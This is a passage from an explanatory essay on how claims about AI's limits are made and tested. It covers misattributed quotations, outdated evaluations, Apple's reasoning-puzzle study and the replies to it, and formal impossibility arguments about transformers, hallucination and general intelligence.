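The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoids some of these problems by publishing dated predictions and scoring them every year. He marks a date red if he was too pessimistic and blue if too optimistic. One of his possible answers is "not in my lifetime", which is a limit claim. Brooks still chooses the questions and grades himself, but he can't quietly drop a prediction once he knows how it turned out.

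### Doubtful quotations

Some of the most popular predictions on these lists may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. The quote appears in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, and Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big "AI Takeover" Come at a Cost* (2021) repeats it from an article in Slate. The academic paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) also cites the *Life* article, as an example of the belief that AI is just around the corner.

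Muehlhauser gives several reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky denied it when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, Brad Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without direction, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

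Even so, Minsky was not a sceptic. In 1967 he wrote, under his own name, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation. Anyone who wants an example of early overconfidence can cite that sentence instead of the *Life* interview.

Simon did write that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but people usually quote this line, his best known, without its context. Lists tend to date it to 1965, while Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. The passage is about how people and machines will divide work, and Simon adds that people will keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

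Reading Simon's prediction in context changes his forecast about employment a good deal, but it only slightly changes his forecast about what machines will be able to do. Comparative advantage concerns who does which job most profitably, and people can keep jobs that machines are able to do. Simon makes the same distinction, saying what machines will be capable of "technologically" before he turns to economics.

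Quoting claims about AI's limits out of context also distorts the record. Mortimer Taube, a librarian and information scientist, wrote in 1960 that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". He didn't deny that a machine could choose good moves. He argued that much of the pleasure of chess lies in seeing how the pieces stand on the board, and that a program which calculates whether a line is empty does not see the line. Without that argument, the quote looks like a terrible prediction about computers. His argument may well be a bad one, but Deep Blue did not refute it.

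A famous saying about technology in general is even less well documented. No record shows that Charles Duell, the US patent commissioner in 1899, announced that everything that can be invented has been invented, though people often credit him with it. In 1940 Eber Jeffery investigated an older version of the story, in which a patent official resigns because nothing is left to invent, and found no such resignation. The closest match was in a report for 1843 by an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, who wrote that the pace of progress seemed to foretell a time "when human improvement must end". Ellsworth was marvelling at how fast inventions were arriving, and in the same report he named fields where he expected more.

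Real predictions usually come with qualifications that make them less satisfying to mock, so an old quotation that is completely wrong is worth checking against the original.

### Old failures in new papers

Other selection effects make limits look more durable than they are. Lists of enthusiasts' failed predictions, for instance, leave out the sceptics' mistakes. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, documents a related problem in language research, where papers present the failures of old systems as if they applied to current ones. This is one form of what he calls underclaiming, which means reporting AI systems as less capable than the evidence shows.

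One of his cases starts with a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who altered a reading test called SQuAD in a way that fooled software but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the harder altered version. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69 on the same tests. Yet later papers still cited the 2017 result, and one from 2020 used it to describe how "current deep learning systems" behave.

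Bowman found the same lag in newly published experiments. He sampled ten papers that analysed language models, all from a 2021 conference. None tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT, which dates from 2018. On one small commonsense test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96 percent. The researchers could have run most of their analyses on DeBERTa with little extra work.

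Claims also lose their qualifications when other people cite them. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument if "meaning" refers to the relation between language and the world outside it. But on that definition a program could translate perfectly without learning meaning, so we can't use the argument to predict how well models do on text tasks. Later papers cited the argument as a finding about model performance.

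The choice of test questions can also distort the record. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, began with 2,200 candidate questions and tested four models on them. Its main review pool kept the 1,013 questions that at most two of the four models got right. The published counts imply that the models averaged 36 percent on this pool, but between 57 and 71 percent on all 2,200. Choosing hard questions is sensible for telling good models apart, but the low score is misleading when read as a measure of what models can do in general.

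In the extreme case, people test questions on a model as they write them and keep only those it gets wrong. Bowman points out that any model that ever makes a mistake can score zero on a test built this way. A careful person could also score zero, because the people who label the answers sometimes disagree about which one is right. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) concludes that such tests guarantee poor results and obscure the abilities they should measure. One paper nevertheless used results of this kind to claim that language models ignore negation.

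Bowman attributes underclaiming mainly to a well-meant reaction against hype, and he thinks it will backfire. A company that can see its software working has little reason to believe researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. One objection is that academics in every field belittle existing work, even where there is no hype to resist, because a paper that offers a solution needs a problem to solve. This explains some of Bowman's own examples better than a reaction against hype does. One paper cites Bender and Koller to motivate a new training technique, which makes little sense if their point was that no such technique can help. Other cases may be carelessness, where the writer of a survey copies an old description of an old result.

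The reply seems right about many of the motives, but it does not weaken Bowman's evidence. If anything, it makes the problem look more lasting, since researchers will still need problems to solve after the hype fades.

The lag has continued. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. It used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the models with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, somewhat more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about four points a year. Most papers don't give their test dates, so the exact size of the gap depends on estimates. Among the 746 usable papers that do, the median gap was 3.5 points. Roughly half of all the abstracts stated their conclusions about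 AI in general rather than about the models tested.

In medicine, the problem is that studies increasingly lag behind the models they test. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the average time between a model's release and the publication of a study naming it rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, were among the furthest behind, and 62 percent of those that named a model tested one from a discontinued family. A doctor who relies on the best evidence may therefore be reading about models that are no longer available.

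A result is not wrong just because it is old, according to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), which audited 40 publications. Researchers also don't seem to pick weak models to get bad results. Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to test models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did, but they found no such difference.

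Old failures mislead more than old successes. If a model passed an exam in 2024, its successors can probably pass it too, but if it failed, its successors may still pass. Developers try to preserve each success and fix each failure, so Bowman asks for extra care only with failures. He wants any paper that reports a failure to make clear what kind of model failed, whether much better models existed, and whether someone designed the test to trick it.

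## Why can a claim of impossibility be refuted but almost never confirmed?

Even a new and carefully reported failure can't establish that a task is impossible for AI. The claim that no language model could ever do a task covers every model, training run, prompt and tool, including those nobody has thought of yet. One success is enough to refute it, but a failure rules out only the case that someone tried, and untried cases remain after any number of failures.

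The philosopher Karl Popper explained this by distinguishing singular statements, which report particular observations or experiments, from universal statements, such as hypotheses and theories. A singular statement can contradict a universal one, but no number of singular statements can prove it. Popper called this an asymmetry between verifiability and falsifiability. The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out, failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none anywhere else.

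No failure by an AI can refute the claim "Some AI will eventually do this", just as no failed search can refute the claim that unicorns exist. A dispute between someone who says "never" and someone who says "eventually" can therefore end only with the sceptic losing. Without proofs, a list of settled "never" claims would contain only refuted ones, even if most such claims were true and every old prediction were remembered.

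A deadline makes some predictions possible to confirm. If someone predicts that nobody will show an AI doing a task by the end of 2029, and nobody does, the prediction is confirmed. This doesn't confirm that the AI of 2029 was unable to do the task, since researchers may have missed the ability.

A proof from stated premises can confirm an impossibility. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Mathematicians have proved that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat with three seats, so no future AI will be able to get them across. But the proof depends on the number of seats, and with four, any number of pairs can cross. Proofs about neural networks and proved limits in science also depend on their premises.

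### What a run of failures shows

Failures do limit how often a system can plausibly succeed. Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest success rate that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small:

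upper bound on the success rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 straight failures, the true success rate could still be 1 percent. At that rate, 500 new attempts would have a 99.3 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of producing at least one success. If software can check the answers, as it can with a formal proof, one success in 500 may be enough. Even after 3,000 straight failures, the rate could still be 0.1 percent, which would give 500 new attempts a 39 percent chance of at least one success.

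The bound covers only attempts like those already made. Three hundred runs of one prompt on one model are evidence about that prompt and that model. Researchers can't sample at random from all possible prompts and training methods, because no list of them exists, so they try the ones they happen to know. Their failures may also share a cause, such as a confusing instruction, and then 300 failures are hardly better evidence than one.

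### Apple's puzzles

The argument over *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple study of June 2025, shows how hard it is to infer a limit from failures. The study used River Crossing and three other puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Checker Jumping involves swapping two rows of counters, and Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

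The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. Solutions could be longer than necessary, but one illegal move meant failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and produces). The researchers analysed 25 attempts for each puzzle size, so a score of zero is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11 percent.

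On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, even though they were well short of their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference.

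Apple's researchers suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Marcus was less cautious in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, arguing that systems that can't manage eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi are not going to "solve physics".

### Replies and answers

One reply was that the models had run out of tokens. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks at most. This limit explains failures on larger puzzles but not at eight disks, where the 255 moves take about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, but suggests that models cut their answers short anyway, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

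The blog post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* describes similar behaviour. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through the algorithm.

Apple's researchers responded by revising their study. They dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that, with eight disks, the first illegal move usually comes around move 40 or 50. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle and found that no answers were cut off. These results are good evidence that token limits did not cause the collapse. They are weaker evidence against Lawsen's suggestion, because a model that stops working through the moves will also make an early mistake.

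Lawsen was right that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution. Sukhareva, in *On Illusion of Thinking*, criticises other parts of his reply but calls this the Apple study's biggest weakness. Apple leaves those puzzles out of its revised version and notes that most models already fail the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismisses Lawsen's reply as an "error-ridden joke" and says its creator has admitted it was one, but the puzzles were unsolvable whatever Lawsen's motives.

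A sudden collapse also has a simpler explanation. If a model gets each move right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is that probability raised to the power of the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% accuracy per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
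| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% |

So a model could go from solving most puzzles to solving almost none without any change in how it works. Sukhareva objects that moves are not independent, because the rest become easier once a solver has found the pattern. The Apple results don't fit a constant error rate well either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The researchers also switched off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and it still solved none of the eight-disk puzzles. With the randomness on, it solved 18.2 percent of them.

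### A million moves without an error

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and often repeated legal moves without making progress. The researchers concluded that such models have intrinsic weaknesses on some complex problems.

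Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues split the task differently and solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. In each call, they gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for a single move. Their software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong. It repeated the call until the model had given one move three more times than any other.

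The voting makes an enormous difference. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer it might give, the correct answer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)³)

At 99.9 percent accuracy per answer, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives roughly a 99.9 percent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely, since one move took 18 rounds of voting.

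Apple's researchers had also supplied an algorithm, so the improvement probably came mostly from having the model make one move at a time and from the voting. The experiment refutes the claim that a system built from language models cannot carry out a very long procedure without error. Because the prompt contained the strategy, it doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini could have planned the solution. It also doesn't show that any model could write out a million moves in one answer.

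Single answers have improved too, though less. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles and found that performance still collapsed suddenly, but at different points for different models. At the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided complete failure. On logic puzzles, GPT-5 Pro succeeded up to the sixth level, while most of the others failed from the third. They used one standard prompt for each puzzle, so these results don't show how well the same models could have done with a better method.

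### Disputed successes

Sceptics can also dispute a success, for example by arguing that the model had already seen the answer. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus accepts that bigger models may solve the puzzles but suspects that some will do so because they were trained on those particular problems. Results on the River Crossing puzzle provide some evidence for this. According to *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, models do much better with three pairs when the prompt uses a common name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals". They sometimes give the right answer even when their working never reached it, which suggests that they had memorised it.

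Researchers can check for memorisation by renaming a puzzle or writing new problems. In June 2025, Marcus drew attention to LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark designed to keep out leaked problems. Models scored zero in its hardest category. Todd's figure of 53 percent for the end of that year suggests rapid progress, though it may include easier problems. Memorisation can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, since there was no earlier proof to memorise.

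Another defence is that the model had help. Lawsen asked several models for a program that would solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. Apple's researchers and Marcus both compare this to using software in a calculus exam, where the teacher is testing whether the student understands the method. That is a fair answer if the claim was about unaided models from the start, but such a claim doesn't support conclusions about the products people use, which often include a tool for running code.

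A success can also be genuine but miss the intended ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the River Crossing puzzle for 100 pairs, but the boat had four seats, so two pairs could row across and one pair could row back repeatedly until everyone had crossed. The same model did much worse with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat. Anyone who had claimed that models cannot plan under tight constraints could reasonably say that the 100-pair puzzle doesn't test this.

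These defences are fair when they follow from the claim's original wording or lead to a testable prediction, such as that the model will fail once someone changes the names. They should also apply to failures. If solving Tower of Hanoi shows only that a model has practised the puzzle, failing at it may show only a lack of practice.

A claim becomes untestable when its defender can explain away any success and won't describe a result that would count against it. Marcus comes close to this when he writes that outsiders "can never know" whether a bigger model has improved or was just trained on the problem. That doubt would apply to almost every success by a model with secret training data, although Marcus has also made predictions with deadlines, which can be proven wrong.

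Enthusiasts can also blame every failure on poor elicitation, and nobody can prove them wrong because there is always another prompt to try. This explanation is more convincing when they name a method and test it, as Meyerson and colleagues did, and less convincing when many teams have tried hard with very different methods and failed. Sceptics can strengthen their case too. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* asks them for either a proof that applies to real models or a strong empirical trend, along with a reason to expect the limit to survive researchers' best efforts to overcome it.

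## What separates a limit in principle from a limit in practice?

Computer scientists have proved several limits on AI, and sceptics often cite these proofs as evidence that some ability is out of reach. Like the River Crossing proof, these apply only where their premises hold, so how much they matter depends on whether real systems fit the premises and how easily engineers can build systems that don't.

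### Six kinds of limit

The table starts with the kinds of limit that are hardest to remove and ends with the easiest.

| Kind of limit | Example from machine learning | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical or mathematical | No learning method beats guessing if every possible pattern is equally likely | None, but real data has structure |
| Physical | A robot controlled by a model 3,000 km away cannot react in under 20 milliseconds | Put the computer closer |
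| Computational cost | Learning to reverse a cryptographic hash function | None known |
| Fixed architecture | A transformer probably cannot track any number of swaps in a single pass | Let it write intermediate steps |
| Training | A plain network may never learn to classify photographs well, even if the right parameters exist | Change the design or the training method |
| Data and money | A model translates a language badly because few texts exist in it | Collect more text, or find methods that need less |

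The mathematical example is a "no free lunch" theorem, one of dozens of results that Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey in *Impossibility Results in AI*. Suppose a program has seen a thousand photographs labelled "cat" or "not cat" and must label one more. If every way of labelling all photographs were equally likely, half of the labellings that fit the first thousand would label the new one "cat", so the program could only guess. Learning works because real photographs of cats look alike. Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some impossibility theorems are too specific, or make hidden assumptions that limit their use.

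The physical example follows from the speed of light, since a signal takes 20 milliseconds to travel 3,000 km and back.

A cryptographic hash function turns a text into a code that is quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, notes that such functions can produce patterns that are easy to generate but not feasible to learn. On training limits, his example is convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image. This design seems to make them particularly easy to train on photographs.

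Logical and physical limits are limits in principle for any machine, while limits of training, data and money are limits in practice. Limits of architecture can be either, depending on which systems the claim covers. A limit that follows from the definition of a transformer is a limit in principle for transformers but only in practice for AI, because engineers can build something else. Limits of computing time depend on the size of the problem, since a task that would take longer than the age of the universe at one size may take a second at a smaller one.

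### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer updates all the tokens at once. This makes it practical to train on thousands of processors. The drawback is that the number of consecutive steps stays the same however long the input is.

Michael Hahn described one consequence in 2020 using parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Changing any digit changes the answer. But in the transformers he analysed, the influence of one digit on the output shrinks in proportion to the length of the string, so on very long strings the network does little better than guessing.

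Merrill and Sabharwal proved a broader result in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). They studied transformers in which the number of binary digits in each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. In a single pass, such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits of simple logic gates, including gates that take a majority vote of their inputs, can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. The proof works because a shallow circuit can carry out each operation inside a transformer layer, and a fixed stack of shallow circuits is still shallow.

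More precision doesn't seem to help. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision far beyond anything practical.

Tracking swaps, for example, is a problem that probably lies outside this class. Five cups stand in a row, someone swaps pairs of them *n* times, and the model has to say where each cup ends up. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that circuits of this kind cannot solve the puzzle for every *n*. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can solve it for every *n* in one pass. A particular model may still manage 20 swaps, or 100, because the theorem is about what happens as *n* grows.

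The limit no longer applies if the model can write before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the number of consecutive steps can grow with the length of the text. In the cup puzzle, the model writes down the new arrangement after each swap. A single pass can then easily work out the next arrangement from the last one and the next swap.

In a 2023 follow-up, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much writing helps. It adds little if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length. A number of steps proportional to the input length is enough for puzzles like the cups, given a slight change to the standard design. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in time that grows no faster than such a power.

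So the theorem about single passes is still true, but it doesn't show that a reasoning model cannot track the cups. The model may, however, have to write out 200 arrangements to follow 200 swaps. Training is a separate obstacle. The models in Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests could write out every move and still made mistakes, even though the procedure is simple enough for a transformer to express.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

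*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) sets out to prove that nobody can eliminate hallucination in language models. It defines a formal world in which a "ground truth" function gives the correct output for every input, and any other output counts as a hallucination. Both the model and the ground truth are computable, meaning a program can compute their outputs.

Proofs of this type use a diagonal argument. We list the successive versions of a model as it trains, list all possible questions, and construct a ground truth that disagrees with version 1 on question 1, version 2 on question 2, and so on. Every version is then wrong about at least one question. To make every version wrong infinitely often, we can choose an answer to question 100 that differs from the answers of all the first 100 versions, and do the same for every other question number. A program can carry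 out this construction, so the ground truth is computable, yet no amount of training will produce a version that gets everything right.

Xu and colleagues conclude that a model used as a general problem solver will inevitably hallucinate. They add that this also holds in the real world, since their formal world is part of it.

The argument is valid, but its ground truth is constructed only to contradict the model and need not resemble anything people ask. The argument also doesn't depend on anything specific to language models. If a program could reproduce a person's answers, the same argument would show that the person inevitably hallucinates. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the theorem to show that models need outside help, such as document search or human review. This is sensible advice, but a model and a fixed set of documents together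 are also a computable system, so one can construct a ground truth that contradicts that system too.

A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail very rarely. For example, it might fail on every question longer than a million words, but hardly anyone will ask one. Suzuki and colleagues make the general point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), arguing that the theorem cannot explain the hallucinations people meet in practice.

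Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reply in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model can decline to answer. They describe a system that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. If the list is correct, the system never states a falsehood. It still hallucinates by Xu and colleagues' definition, because "I don't know" differs from the correct answer. The two papers use "hallucinate" differently, so a model can avoid inventing answers even though the theorem shows that no model can know everything.

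A model that declines nearly every question is useless. The practical problem is getting models to decline when they are likely to be wrong, and Kalai and colleagues partly blame benchmarks for the lack of progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model maximises its score by always guessing. If benchmarks deducted three points for a wrong answer, the expected score from answering with probability *p* of being right would be *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 75 percent.

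### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued since 2022 that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can deal with the world as well as people can, is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restated the argument in October 2026. It has four main premises:

1. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings.
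2. Complex systems are non-ergodic.
3. Learning from data is reliable only if future data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is not so for non-ergodic systems.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models, so a computer cannot be intelligent unless someone can obtain an adequate model of intelligence.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system, but points out that AI researchers want to reproduce what the brain does, not the brain itself. Whether thinking must be as complex as the brain is a separate question.

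In the second premise, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5 percent a round, so players who start with $100 average about $13,150 after 100 rounds. But a typical player wins half the rounds and ends up with about 52 cents.

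The gamble is non-ergodic, but that short calculation still models it perfectly well. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. That may be true, but it would mean that non-ergodicity alone doesn't prevent modelling. Their argument has to rely on the other properties they list, such as dependence on context and the lack of a stable set of possible states.

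The third premise is correct as a statement about guarantees. Good training results don't guarantee that a model will do well if it meets a different distribution after training, but it still might. People have no such guarantee either, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. They need a further reason why a machine could not.

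Landgrebe and Smith's reason is the fourth premise, that a computer needs a model and nobody can obtain one. Rapaport objects that they show only that this is impossible with current mathematics. He also suggests that an imperfect model may be good enough, since a self-driving car needs to be only about as safe as a human driver. Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument does not depend on perfection. They think mathematics cannot capture, at any level of exactness, even how a foraging parrot deals with a new situation. Yet they accept that language models are partial models of a complex system and get syntax mostly right. Experiments are needed to find out how much a partial model can do.

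A common reply to Landgrebe and Smith cites the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including the brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture and that the simulation would need the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ particles. They assert the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models", but do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had the equations and the data.

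That is a much weaker claim than mathematical impossibility. It amounts to a prediction that people will never find the right models, even with the help of learning algorithms. They also argue that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and could not forecast an open environment. But people can't forecast an open environment either, and a machine that coped as well as one person would surely count as generally intelligent.

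They make one testable prediction, which is that machines will not cope with token sequences absent from their training material. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* provides strong evidence against it. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced a disproof almost a month after releasing GPT-5.5 Pro, so the model's training data could not have included a public one. Other researchers then had the model brainstorm, write out and review a solution with web search off. It produced a correct or essentially correct disproof in all eight trials, and the proofs varied.

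The researchers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so eight out of eight is not a success rate for open problems in general. Landgrebe and Smith could also answer that mathematics has fixed rules and so belongs with what they call logic systems, which machines can handle. That reasonably defends their claims about conversation or everyday life, but it means giving up the broader prediction about new sequences. They also cite flaws in benchmarks, though they concede that these flaws don't show that AGI is impossible.

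### The intractability theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that creating human-like AI by learning from human data is intractable. The argument uses complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A problem is intractable if no method can solve every case without the time growing explosively.

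They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has error-free data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She must find a program *A*, within a given size limit, that does slightly better than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| ÷ |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* binary digits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If two out of ten possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice would be human-like 20 percent of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(*n*). The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time.

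The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given random pairs (*x*, *y*), the task is to decide whether some small, efficient program always predicts *y* from *x*, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could feed it the pairs, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, then test the resulting program on new pairs. If the program beat chance, that would show that a good program exists, and if repeated attempts failed, there would almost certainly be none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist.

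Guerzhoy finds the flaw in the step where the proof feeds the pairs to the method. Dr Ingenia needed a method that learns human behaviour, but the pairs may have nothing to do with people. If the method only has to learn human behaviour, there is no reason to expect it to work on them. If it has to learn every pattern that a computer can efficiently generate, the proof works, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have long known.

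He shows how much the proof would rule out by replacing human behaviour with image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, would also be intractable. Neural networks have done this since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues' best answer is that human behaviour may be almost as varied as computation itself, because a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Guerzhoy replies that learning may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps a person writes down, just as writing steps makes the cup puzzle easier for a transformer. If the data leave out something essential, such as the key to a secret code, he argues that nobody could learn the behaviour, but we would learn little about human intelligence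 from that. He also notes that people may mostly follow known algorithms, for which program code already exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues say their assumptions are generous to Dr Ingenia, so the real task must be even harder. But they also require her method to work on any data, which is harder than learning from people, and Guerzhoy points out that this could outweigh the help she gets. Van Rooij and colleagues call the apparent success of current AI a "decoy" that careful testing exposes. Failures in such tests are evidence about the models tested, but without a sound link to human behaviour, the theorem gives no reason to expect the failures to continue.

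Their more modest conclusion, that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable, survives the criticism, and Guerzhoy agrees with it.

### Four recurring slips

Many arguments about the limits of AI draw too strong a conclusion from a sound result. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts well-known arguments by the kind of limit they invoke and finds that even those that can be stated formally are far from proofs. Four mistakes are especially common.

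Worst-case results can be a poor guide to practice. No known method quickly decides, for every logical formula, whether it has a solution, but Guerzhoy notes that some kinds of formula are easy. Other problems are hard in typical cases too, and modern cryptography depends on them, so the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far when it denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on AI's abilities. If P equalled NP, every problem with quickly checkable solutions would also be quick to solve. According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits this would bring, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

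A limit on solving a problem exactly may not prevent an adequate solution. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes large pretrained models as approximations to it. The models are useful even though the gap is still large and will never close completely.

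**From a bare model to a model with tools.** A language model on its own may write a convincing proof with a mistake in it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaProof, a system that works inside Lean, which rejects invalid steps. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver-medal score.

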